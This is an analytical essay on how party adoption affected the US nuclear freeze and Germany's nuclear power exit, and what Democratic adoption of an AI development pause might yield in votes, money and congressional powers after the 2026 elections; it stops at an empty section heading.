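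Democrats had 256 House seats in 2009, but 44 of them voted against the bill, and it passed only because eight Republicans supported it. If those eight had voted no, it would have lost 211 to 220. In the Senate, Democrats had 59 and sometimes 60 seats. Curry and Lee report that several senators from states with coal or oil were expected to vote no, so the bill needed between three and five Republicans. Compromises in committee had also alienated some Democrats who cared about conservation, and leaders never even called a vote to end debate. The House sponsors had already weakened the bill to get it through, for instance by giving away most of the permits at first, and Greenpeace opposed the result. Supporters of the cause therefore had to accept large concessions and still did not get a law.

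The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered hundreds of billions of dollars for cleaner energy and passed through reconciliation with no Republican votes. But in 2025 a Republican Congress used the same procedure to end many of the act's tax credits early.

Congress continued to pass other environmental laws by large margins after the parties divided. The laws of 1996, 2016 and 2020 all passed under divided government, with Republicans controlling at least one chamber. They addressed narrower problems, and industry had reasons to support the last two. In 2016, chemical companies preferred one national system to a growing number of state rules. In 2020, American manufacturers of hydrofluorocarbons, which are used in refrigerators and warm the climate, had substitutes to sell. The 2020 law requires an 85% reduction in these chemicals over about fifteen years. Even a very divided Congress could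 pass a strict limit on a product when its makers expected to do well under the new rules.

We can't attribute the whole difference between the two periods to the party home. Smog and burning rivers were visible problems near where voters lived, whereas much of the benefit of limiting greenhouse gases goes to other countries and later generations. Fossil fuels were also more important to the economy than most of the products Congress had regulated before. Climate politics may have divided the parties partly because limiting emissions was so costly. A climate bill might have failed in 2009 even if the parties had never divided over the environment. Republicans also controlled the House for most of the period after 1994, so their leaders could keep environmental bills off the floor.

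The timing still resembles that of the Wagner Act and the limit on Medicaid payments for abortion. Environmentalists also won their strongest laws before they had a party home, when they had supporters in both parties. Each cause later had a party that shared its aims but seldom had the votes to pass another law as important.

Some of the old laws became more useful once environmentalists had a party home, because a party that controls the presidency can do a great deal with an existing law, though only until the other party wins. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases were pollutants under the Clean Air Act. President Obama could then regulate cars and power plants under a law Nixon had signed, even though Congress had not passed his climate bill. Trump reversed many of these rules, President Joe Biden wrote new ones, and Trump set out to reverse those after he returned to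 office in 2025.

The alliance has also helped protect the laws. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House passed a bill to weaken the Clean Water Act by 240 votes to 185. Clinton threatened to veto it, and the Senate never voted on it. Some Republicans from the Northeast still supported strict environmental rules and voted with the Democrats.

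## Two earlier demands to halt a technology

An AI pause would require developers to stop, and few of those environmental laws required that of an industry. Two movements of the 1980s did ask government for a halt. The American nuclear freeze campaign wanted the superpowers to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals, and the Democrats adopted its demand within about four years. West Germany's anti-nuclear movement wanted to close the country's nuclear power plants. Its activists helped found a small party, the Greens, before one of the two big parties adopted that goal.

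### The freeze before the Democrats adopted it

Randall Forsberg, a young defense researcher, began drafting the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in December 1979. It proposed a mutual and verifiable halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons by the United States and the Soviet Union. The historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that several peace groups were already asking the United States to stop on its own. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop. But no American law could bring about a mutual halt by itself, because the freeze, like the worldwide ban in the AI pause bill, depended partly on foreign governments.

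Forsberg's strategic plan called for the campaign to enter electoral politics only after it had won over peace groups, large interest groups and the general public. Local activists put the freeze on the November 1980 ballot in western Massachusetts without waiting for that support, and 59 of 62 towns voted for it. Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Ronald Reagan on the same day.

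Reagan's presidency then led many more people to join the campaign. He began a large nuclear buildup, and members of his administration talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. In a chapter of *How Social Movements Matter*, the sociologist David Meyer compares two demonstrations in New York, each timed for a United Nations session on disarmament. The first drew 15,000 people in the late 1970s, and the second drew about a million on June 12, 1982.

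That fall the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties, which covered about a third of the American electorate. It won in nine of the states and in all but three of the local votes. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72%, with 20% opposed, almost the same as the year before. By then most large religious bodies, 25 national unions and the main union federation had endorsed it. The campaign had this public support and these allies before the Democratic Party put the freeze in its platform, so neither can count as a benefit of the party's adopting it.

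### What Congress voted on

Hardly anyone in Congress was paying attention to the freeze in late 1981, according to an interview in WGBH's *Congress under the New Reagan Administration*. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced a freeze resolution, and Representative Edward Markey, a Democrat, led the effort in the House. These were the main votes:

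| Date | Where | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1982 | House committee | Approve a freeze resolution | Approved, 26–9 |
| August 5, 1982 | House | Replace the freeze with support for Reagan's arms talks | Replaced, 204–202 |
| March 1983 | House committee | Approve a new freeze resolution | Approved, 27–9 |
| May 4, 1983 | House | Pass the new resolution, as amended | Passed, 278–149 |
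| October 31, 1983 | Senate | Kill a freeze amendment | Killed, 58–40 |
| October 5, 1984 | Senate | Kill a freeze amendment | Killed, 55–42 |

In August 1982 the freeze lost narrowly in the House. William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, offered a substitute that kept the word "freeze" but applied it only after both sides had cut their forces substantially. Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590* (1982) records that the House accepted the substitute by two votes, so one member changing sides would have produced a tie and defeated it. The House then passed the rewritten resolution by 273 to 125, and that vote alone could make it look as if the freeze had won easily.

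Democrats gained 26 House seats that November. Peace organizations claimed some of the credit, though unemployment was above 10% and the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm. The new House spent 42 hours over six days on the freeze, according to *The nuclear freeze resolution* (Mackay, 1983). Few of the bills discussed so far received that much floor time, so the freeze was a legislative priority for House Democrats in the spring of 1983.

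It is less clear what the 42 hours achieved. The resolution was not binding, and Reagan would almost certainly have vetoed it, as NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported. Opponents and doubtful supporters also amended it heavily. Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983) summarizes the final text, which contains several provisions that conflict with the original demand:

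- The United States could keep modernizing and deploying weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement.
- Even under a freeze, each side could replace old weapons one for one with weapons of the same type.
- The freeze on delivery systems did not cover submarines.
- The resolution promised continued research to keep the American deterrent superior.

Another amendment, by the Georgia Democrat Elliott Levitas, would cancel the freeze unless arms reductions followed within a "reasonable, specified period of time". Reagan called it "especially welcome" in a statement (Reagan Library, 1983). The House Republican leader, Bob Michel, said that "the pure 'freeze' has lost".

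The resolution committed its supporters to little, as a second vote showed. Later that month the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Since 278 members had voted for the freeze and the House has 435 seats, at least 82 members must have voted for both. In December 1982 Congress had held up money to start building the MX, and Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, celebrated that vote as the first successful rebellion against a major weapons program in American history. The delay lasted less than six months, although Congress limited the number of MX missiles to 50 in 1985.

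The freeze kept some Republican support as it became a Democratic priority. Sixty Republicans voted for the final resolution, but on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the number of Republicans backing the freeze fell from seven in 1982 to four in 1983, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze* and Time's *Old resolutions never die, they just get amended*. The committee's membership had changed after the election, so this is only weak evidence that Democratic leadership on the issue drove Republicans away.

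In the Republican-controlled Senate, Kennedy twice tried to attach the freeze to bills that raised the limit on government debt. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983) reported that when senators killed his first attempt, they also signaled support for Reagan's alternative, a "build-down" in which new weapons would replace a larger number of old ones. The Democratic convention then put the freeze in the party's platform. Senators killed the second attempt a year after the first, as Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 654* (1984) shows. Support for Kennedy's side rose from 40 senators to 42 between the two votes.

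### The 1984 election and the campaign's decline

Democratic leaders in the House gave the freeze floor time in 1983, and the July 1984 platform committed the national party to it. The platform called for a mutual and verifiable freeze on testing, production and deployment, as the movement had asked, but left the complete freeze to be negotiated after a series of temporary halts. The party's presidential nominee, Walter Mondale, supported the freeze but also a new single-warhead missile and the Stealth bomber, so Meyer's chapter says only that he "ostensibly" embraced it.

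Activists including Pam Solo, one of the campaign's leaders, set up Freeze Voter, a political action committee to raise money and recruit volunteers for candidates who supported the freeze. The committee let the cause reward its allies in elections, which the referendums could not do. Any new donations it attracted helped the cause, but they paid for campaigns that ended in November.

Mondale, who had promised a freeze, lost 49 of the 50 states and received about 41% of the vote. Polls the year before had put support for the freeze at 72%. If voters in 1984 held the same views as the public in 1983, at least 31% of them supported the freeze but didn't vote for Mondale. Almost all of these people must have voted for Reagan, and they would have made up about half of his supporters. Like the Missourians who later voted for both Trump and abortion rights, they agreed with a cause but voted against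 its party. Many may have thought Reagan wanted arms control too, since he was saying so by then.

According to Wittner, press coverage fell quickly after 1983, before the party wrote its platform and before Mondale lost. The decline in attention therefore can't have started because the national party adopted the freeze, although the House vote in May 1983 may have contributed by making the issue look settled. Local groups kept pressing their representatives after the election, but the freeze disappeared from national debate.

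The campaign was a loose coalition of local groups, so its members and income are hard to add up. Its petitions had collected more than 2.3 million signatures by 1982. In 1987 it merged with the older National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy to form what is now Peace Action. That group has over 100,000 members, or about one for every 23 signatures, though the comparison is rough because signing a petition takes much less effort than joining. Still, the campaign left behind a national group that has survived for decades, which is more than the antiwar coalition of the 2000s left.

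### Absorbed by the party or heard by the president

One reading is that American institutions absorbed the freeze movement. Meyer (1990), in *A Winter of Discontent*, examines the political opening that let the movement grow, the politicians and groups that mediated between it and the government, and the activists' own efforts. He argues that the American system weakens protest movements by giving them so many ways to participate. Moderates move into lobbying and elections, radicals lose their audience, and the demand becomes a technical question that no longer threatens anyone. In 1982 arms control groups and members of Congress took up the freeze partly because it was a popular way to criticize Reagan, whether or not they wanted a freeze.

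Maar agrees that politicians used the freeze to win elections and then watered it down, and the support of at least 82 representatives for both the freeze and the MX is good evidence for this. He gives equal weight to Reagan's counterattack. In March 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to defend against nuclear missiles, which let him promise safety from nuclear war without a freeze. White House memos that Maar found openly discuss how to take over the movement's language. One anonymous memo suggested using abortion to divide the Catholic bishops, who had endorsed the freeze but agreed with Reagan on abortion.

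Wittner argues that the movement pushed Reagan toward arms control. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the administration had seen the freeze as "a serious partisan political threat" that could affect the 1984 election. In April 1982, a month after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the fall of 1983, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons.

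The freeze movement also had help from Europe. NATO planned to station new American missiles there, and German protesters demanded that neither side have such weapons. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt turned this demand into a proposal, and the Reagan administration adopted it in 1981 because officials were convinced the Soviets would refuse. When Mikhail Gorbachev later accepted, Reagan could hardly back out. The resulting 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles.

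There are good objections to giving the movement most of the credit. Reagan seems to have sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, as The Nation's *Remembering June 12* argues from the records of his 1986 summit with Gorbachev. He also needed a Soviet leader who would negotiate. Wittner replies that Gorbachev had absorbed the ideas of Western peace groups. But Wittner goes too far when he writes that by the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. The US Navy began deploying the new Trident II submarine missile in 1990, and the Air Force received its first operational Stealth bomber in 1993.

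A halt to testing was the part of the freeze that became American law. In 1992 a Democratic Congress attached a nine-month moratorium to a spending bill that President George H. W. Bush wanted for other reasons, and President Bill Clinton extended the moratorium the next year. Hatfield was again one of the main sponsors, so this success also depended on someone outside the party that had adopted the cause.

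The two readings can be reconciled. Meyer himself concludes that the movement visibly lost on its central demand but changed political rhetoric in ways that later affected policy. In *How to Save the World*, Meyer (2024) adds that protest declines when governments appear able to manage the danger, even if they have not removed it. For example, after the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the protests faded and the number of tests rose, because the superpowers moved them underground.

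This also suggests that the Democrats were not the main reason the freeze movement shrank. Peace movements in most Western countries faded by the mid-1980s, regardless of what left-wing parties there had done. The Democrats probably contributed the threat McFarlane described. Reagan had reason to soften his policy because a rival was ready to use the freeze against him, and that threat worked best before the election. After he won, Democrats could do little for the freeze that they had not already tried.

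### Germany's exit from nuclear power

In February 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned nuclear plant at Wyhl, in the southwest of West Germany, and the plant was never built. Larger demonstrations followed elsewhere. At the time, every party in the national parliament, the Bundestag, supported nuclear power, including the Social Democratic Party (SPD), which led the government under Schmidt. In 1980 environmental and anti-nuclear activists joined others to found the Greens.

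The new party won 1.5% of the vote that year, 5.6% in 1983 and 8.3% in 1987. Protests against NATO's missiles helped it enter the Bundestag in 1983. Meyer's chapter describes these protests as the broadest campaign of its kind in West German history. The protesters failed to keep the missiles out, but they won over the SPD, which had just lost power and no longer had to defend Schmidt's decision.

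Nuclear power followed a similar course. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 spread radioactive fallout over West Germany, the SPD resolved at its August congress to end nuclear power within ten years. The promise was easier to make because the party was in opposition nationally. It remained there until 1998, so the ten years ended without a phase-out law. The SPD could still act in states it governed, because German states license nuclear plants. In North Rhine-Westphalia, an SPD government withheld permission to run a finished reactor at Kalkar that had cost about seven billion marks. The project's backers abandoned it in 1991, and the reactor never produced electricity.

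In 1998 the SPD and the Greens formed a national government, and their coalition agreement promised to write an irreversible nuclear exit into law. Many Greens had wanted to close the plants immediately, while Chancellor Gerhard Schröder wanted an exit that the power companies would accept without compensation. The government reached a deal with the companies in 2000. The law that took effect in April 2002 banned new commercial plants and limited how much more electricity each existing plant could produce, based on a total operating life of about 32 years. Companies could transfer these allowances between plants, so the law set no fixed closing dates. The first plant to close under the law was Stade, in November 2003.

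The compromise strained the Greens' organization. Party membership fell from about 52,000 in 1998 to 44,000 in 2002, though many members left because the government had joined NATO's war over Kosovo. In 2001 the Green environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, asked party members not to protest against trains carrying nuclear waste, because the shipments were now part of the agreed nuclear exit. Anti-nuclear groups outside the party protested anyway, and their independence from the party later proved useful.

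In 2010 a coalition of conservatives and Free Democrats under Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the lives of Germany's nuclear plants by an average of 12 years. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Merkel ordered the oldest plants to shut down. Later that month, organizers counted about 250,000 people at protests in four cities. The next day the Greens won 24% of the vote in Baden-Württemberg, a state that Merkel's party had governed for almost 58 years, and they went on to lead the state's government. In June the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close eight plants at once and the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. The Greens voted for the law along with the conservatives.

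Merkel said that Fukushima had changed her view of the risks. She acted before the state election, but she knew it was coming, so nobody can say how far fear of the Greens influenced her. Most other countries with nuclear plants did not close them in response to the accident. Germany already had a large anti-nuclear movement, a party that would benefit from delay, and an earlier nuclear exit law to return to.

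Three plants closed at the end of 2021. The government let the last three run until April 15, 2023, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused an energy shortage. The state also agreed in 2021 to pay the power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. The exit does not cover everything the movement opposed, since plants at Gronau and Lingen still enrich uranium and make nuclear fuel for other countries.

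### What proportional representation added

Germany distributes seats in the Bundestag roughly in proportion to each party's share of the vote, and a party normally needs at least 5% to win any. In 1998 the Greens won 6.7% of the vote and 47 of 669 seats without finishing first in any district. Under the rules for US House elections, the same votes would have won them no seats. The SPD had 298 seats and needed 335 for a majority, so the Greens' 47 were enough to make Schröder chancellor.

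The Greens used those seats to get a written promise in the coalition agreement and the ministry responsible for nuclear safety. If Schröder had ignored the promise, they could have left the government, and he would have lost his majority. An American movement that helps a party win may get a plank in the platform, but its supporters can't withdraw from the government if the president ignores it. The Greens' leverage was limited because the SPD could also have formed a majority with the Free Democrats or the conservatives. This helps explain why the plants were allowed 32 years of operation.

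Proportional representation also gave anti-nuclear voters the alternative that Frymer's captured voters lack. A West German who thought the SPD too friendly to nuclear power could vote Green without giving up the chance of a left-wing government. The SPD therefore had a reason to compete for these voters before it needed a coalition partner.

The two movements also differed in how they were funded. West German law repaid campaign costs according to a party's share of the vote, provided it won at least 0.5%. In the 1979 European election, a list that preceded the Greens won 3.2% and no seats, but it received well over four million marks, far more than it had spent. The movement could use this money to build a party, whereas Freeze Voter had to start from private donations.

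A cause that relies on a small party also risks losing its representation in parliament. In 1990, when other parties were campaigning on German unification, the western Greens fell to 4.8% of the vote and lost all their seats. A law that a small party wins in a coalition may not last either. Belgium also elects its parliament proportionally, and Green parties in its government secured a similar nuclear exit law in 2003. Later governments postponed closures, and parliament repealed the law in 2025. Germany's exit survived because the conservatives eventually accepted it.

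New Zealand is a useful check on how much of this depends on the voting system. In the 1980s it elected its parliament from single-member districts and had two dominant parties. Its anti-nuclear movement wanted to keep out ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power. The Labour Party took up the demand in opposition, won the 1984 election and put the ban into law in 1987. According to Meyer's chapter, Prime Minister David Lange first tried to soften the policy by suggesting that the United States send an old frigate that probably carried no nuclear weapons, but his cabinet refused to let the ship in. Support for the ban rose from about 50% in 1982 to 76% in March 1985, partly because New Zealanders resented American pressure.

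Labour could act quickly without proportional representation because New Zealand's parliament has one chamber, no filibuster and no president with a veto. The ban also did the country little harm, since the United States reduced military cooperation but never imposed trade sanctions. An American party that adopts a demand to stop something therefore lacks both the pressure that a small party can put on a larger one and a parliamentary majority's ability to pass its own bills. The freeze would probably have needed that ability more than the pressure, because the House had already voted for a version of it, but it would still have needed Soviet agreement.

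The table starts when a major party adopts the demand, so for Germany it leaves out the six years when the Greens were the main party home for the nuclear exit.

| | American nuclear freeze | German nuclear exit |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption by a major party | Democrats, platform of July 1984 | Social Democrats, congress of August 1986 |
| Time from adoption to law | No law for the full freeze; about 8 years to a halt in testing | Almost 16 years to the first exit law; nearly 37 to the last closure |
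| What government enacted | A testing moratorium in 1992, after a nonbinding House resolution in 1983 | A ban on new plants and limits on existing ones in 2002; fixed closing dates in 2011 |
| Match with the demand | Partial: testing stopped and treaties cut the arsenals, but deployment of new weapons continued | Close but slow: all power plants closed, while uranium enrichment and fuel production continued |

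## What party adoption would give an AI pause

The Democrats who took up the nuclear freeze controlled only one chamber of Congress. From January 2027 the party will control both, but President Trump, who opposes slowing AI, can veto its bills until January 2029. If Democratic leaders adopted the demand for a pause now, the demand would probably gain many votes in Congress, a lot of attention and some organizational help. It would gain little money, and a pause would almost certainly not become law during Trump's term.

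### Votes in the new Congress

Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In the House, they have won at least 259 of the 435 seats and Republicans at least 173, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Skinner (2026) reported in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* that three races were still open on December 2: a recount in Minnesota, where the Democrat led by 324 votes, and two runoffs in Louisiana on December 12. Democrats will therefore finish with 259 to 262 House seats.

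Even if every Democrat voted for a pause, the bill would need four Republican senators to end debate, and overriding a veto would take a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate and about a sixth of those in the House. But some Democrats would vote no, and each one adds to the number of Republicans the bill needs. The table uses the lower House total of 259:

| Democrats voting yes | Senate votes | Republicans needed for 60 | Republicans needed for 67 | House votes | Republicans needed for 290 |
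|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56 | 4 | 11 | 259 | 31 |
| 90% | 50 | 10 | 17 | 233 | 57 |
| 75% | 42 | 18 | 25 | 194 | 96 |

If 75% of House Democrats supported the bill, it would need Republican votes to pass. The party can lose at most 41 of its 259 members and still reach 218 votes. In 2009, 44 House Democrats voted against their leaders' climate bill, and the same number of defections would leave a pause bill three votes short.

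The Sanders-Casar bill had no Republican sponsors at its launch, so it might lose few Republican votes directly if the Democrats adopted it. Other AI bills might lose more. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and children's online safety among the proposals with support in both parties. These could lose Republican votes if Republicans came to see AI safety in general as a Democratic cause.

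After the election, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) reports that he had promised to "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though he later said he might work with Democrats on healthcare.

### How much AI mattered to voters

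A party might adopt a pause anyway if it expected the position to win elections. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters in the network's exit polls, and that most voters saw AI doing more harm than good. NBC's exit poll had similar results, with 23% of voters calling data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% calling them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Among Democrats, 65% gave one of those two answers about AI and data centers, compared with 39% of Republicans.

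These numbers are less impressive than they look, because voters could call any number of issues major. In early exit-poll results from CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major issue, and about as many said so of the cost of living. Very few people chose AI when pollsters asked them to pick one issue. Cato Institute (2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll from October in which less than 1% of the electorate considered AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress. A Gallup poll ranked the subject tenth of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change. Mills (2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, also found that AI was the main reason for just 1% of votes.

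Voters who would choose a party because it supports a pause must be a fraction of that 1%, and many of them probably vote Democratic already. So adopting the cause would win the party very few votes at present.

We can't infer from the election result how many votes AI moved. Trump's approval stood at 38% in the early exit polls, the cost of living worried voters in both parties, and most voters thought the war with Iran had been a mistake. Under those conditions Democrats would have gained many seats without mentioning AI. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott announced a halt to new data center permits before the election and still lost. A bad year for Republicans explains his loss just as well as the theory that voters punish insincere conversions on AI.

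Buchanan's poll suggests that Democrats could regulate AI without much risk. Respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries the party should crack down on. A pause is riskier than the rules these respondents probably had in mind. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Many Americans own such shares through their retirement accounts, and a party that halted AI development would have to answer to these shareholders.

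### Votes against data centers

Restrictions on data centers won most of the local votes, but those results don't necessarily show support for an AI pause. Ballotpedia counted 41 local measures on November 3, and opponents of development won 40 of them. Other counts differ, presumably because they include different kinds of measures. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) cites a tally of roughly 45 measures, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed.

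Cato objects to treating these results as a national mandate. Twenty-one of the successful measures were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval. Cato thinks such decisions belong to local communities, and it criticizes Senator Sanders for using the results to call for a national ban. The institute generally opposes regulation of this kind, but its objection is sound. By Ballotpedia's count, Ohio would account for more than half of the victories. The places that voted were also probably not typical, since a town seldom holds a referendum on data centers unless someone wants to build one there.

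The reasons people give are a better guide to what they want. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 65% opposed data centers in their communities, including 52% of Republicans. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. One of them wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is fairly close to the argument for a pause. Most of the other opponents would presumably be satisfied if the data center were built somewhere else.

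Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told a Newsweek panel that voters weren't angry about any one use of AI but felt that the world was "spinning faster" and out of their control. His impression comes from conversations, and we can't infer from it what voters would give up to slow things down. Still, a pause campaign could appeal to that feeling more easily than to a complaint about noise.

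Opposition to data centers was also correlated with support for Democrats. In the August survey, 48% of opponents planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican, and a link remained after the researchers accounted for partisanship, ideology and demographics. But most Republicans in the CBS exit poll also opposed a data center in their area, and most of these opponents still voted Republican. Democratic leaders can promise lower electricity bills to keep the voters they gained, which would be much easier politically than promising to halt AI development.

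### Money from people in technology

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI in the 2026 elections, and NDTV Profit compared their results two days after the vote:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Spending | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Winners among the candidates for Congress it backed | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |
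| Prominent donors | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman |

Leading the Future had a success rate of 85%, against 59% for Public First, but this is weak evidence of its influence because it supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its help. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on such seats. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on South Carolina's Senate race, and their candidate lost.

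Public First took more risks. It spent about $15 million, nearly a quarter of its total, backing Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for the House. Leading the Future, the industry's network, spent more than $8 million against him. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not give the industry a friendlier nominee.

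Supporters of stricter AI rules were able to raise a large sum through Public First without any party having adopted a pause, but little of that money would be available to support one. NDTV Profit describes both networks as promoters of AI, and a pause would stop the main work of one of Public First's funders. Public First also supports candidates in both parties, including Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. If Democrats adopted the pause and Republicans united against it, Public First might have to choose between the parties.

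Democratic donors disagree about the industry too. Ron Conway, an investor who gives large sums to Democrats, distanced himself from Leading the Future in October. But he then started an effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and the party, so he seems unlikely to finance a halt. Other Democratic groups want to restrict AI companies, but for their own reasons. Pete Maysmith of the League of Conservation Voters credits the data center issue with helping Sherrod Brown win the Senate race in Ohio, and the head of Climate Power said it "really defined affordability". These groups have good reasons to pay for more campaigns against data centers, but to fund a campaign for a pause, they would also have to care about what companies train there.

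Party donors would most likely add money for milder rules and for fights over data centers. New money for the pause itself would have to come mainly from small donors and from rich people who already fear that AI could kill everyone. The party's fundraising system would help reach the small donors, but much of their money would go to candidates, as in earlier cases.

Adoption would almost certainly lead opponents of a pause to spend more. Leading the Future spent its $54 million to prevent rules much weaker than a pause, and it still has just over $20 million. Its donors could pay far more. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in this election, mostly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election. All three had many aims besides AI, but these sums suggest how much they could spend if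 Congress came close to stopping their companies' most important work.

Such spending can also provoke opposition. The campaign against Bores mobilized AI safety advocates, and Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees protested. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects legislators to be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money. That may be true for AI rules that two-thirds of voters want. But voters have heard few arguments about a pause so far, and expensive advertising has more influence on undecided people.

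### What pause groups could offer a party

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023, and it now organizes protests and lobbying in several countries. Holly Elmore leads a separate American organization, PauseAI US. The protests have been small compared with those of earlier movements. One outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 drew several dozen people. In March 2026 protesters marched from OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to xAI's office to demand a pause. We don't have current figures for the groups' members, staff and budgets, so we can't say exactly what they would bring to an alliance. But the movements that Schlozman calls anchoring groups had millions of members who met every week in churches or union halls, and a young protest group would fall far short of that even with 50,000 members.

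Small groups can matter in close races. Virginia Foxx of North Carolina, a Republican in the House since 2005, lost by about 330 votes in November, and Scott DesJarlais of Tennessee by about 280. If 100 volunteers had each brought four more supporters to the polls for either candidate, that candidate would have won. But hardly anyone knows in advance which races will be that close. A pause group would probably have more influence in Democratic primaries.

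The movement's rarest resource may be people who understand the technology. Congress has few experts, and some employees of AI companies have endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. Such people can help define the systems a pause would cover and tell a committee which documents to ask for. They can also pressure their employers, as OpenAI's staff did over Brockman's donation. A party would value that help even though it doesn't win elections.

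Adoption would mainly give the pause groups allies. Unions worry about jobs and environmental groups about power plants, and both have the staff and local chapters that a young movement lacks. It is uncertain whether they would work for a pause when it isn't their main concern. They might ask the pause groups to support their bills in return, and Republican members would probably leave if the pause groups did this often. Until 2024 Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats, so a movement that recruited only Democrats would lose many possible members.

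The antiwar movement lost its crowds after its party won the presidency. A pause movement allied with the Democrats would face less of that risk before 2029, since its members would still have a hostile president to march against. The danger would come if a Democrat promised a pause, won in 2028 and then settled for testing rules. Organizers could prepare by keeping an organization outside the alliance, as the German anti-nuclear groups did. Tax law may require something similar, because American charities cannot legally endorse candidates.

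### What a majority can do without the president

Control of Congress gives a party several powers that don't depend on Trump, though none of them can impose a pause:

| Action | What it requires | What it could do for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings and subpoenas | A committee majority | Make executives testify under oath and produce documents |
| A House vote on a pause bill | A House majority | Record which members support it |
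| Refusing to override state AI laws | No action by Congress | Leave stricter state laws in force |
| Rejecting presidential nominees | A Senate majority | Give leaders something to bargain with |
| Conditions in spending bills | 60 senators and the president's signature | Limit what federal agencies do or buy |
| Taxes on AI companies | A Senate majority, through reconciliation, and the president's signature | Make AI development more expensive |
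| A legal pause | 60 senators and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers | Stop development |

Hearings will be the most useful of these powers over the next two years. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. In January they will be able to back such requests with subpoenas. If subpoenaed documents revealed a dangerous incident that a company had hidden, the pause might gain more support than campaigning has brought it so far. The documents might equally show that the companies' safeguards mostly work, in which case a hearing would help the pause's opponents.

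Spending bills can be hard to veto, because a president who rejects one may shut down part of his own government. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, says Democrats could try to add AI rules to the bills that Congress has to pass every year. The nuclear testing moratorium of 1992 became law that way. But the government carried out those tests, so Congress could stop them by refusing to fund them, whereas AI companies pay for their own training. Congress could forbid agencies to buy from a company that trains systems above a certain size, which would put pressure on companies with large federal contracts. To stop a private company outright, the bill would have to include a prohibition, which Trump would have a strong reason to reject.

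Reconciliation requires the president's signature too. Senator Chuck Schumer named reconciliation as one way for Democrats to act if Republicans won't cooperate (Smith and Worcester, 2026, *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge*). Democratic leaders on the tax committees want to look at taxes on AI and data centers. A tax could slow development somewhat, though a company that expects enormous profits would probably pay it.

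### What Democrats plan for 2027

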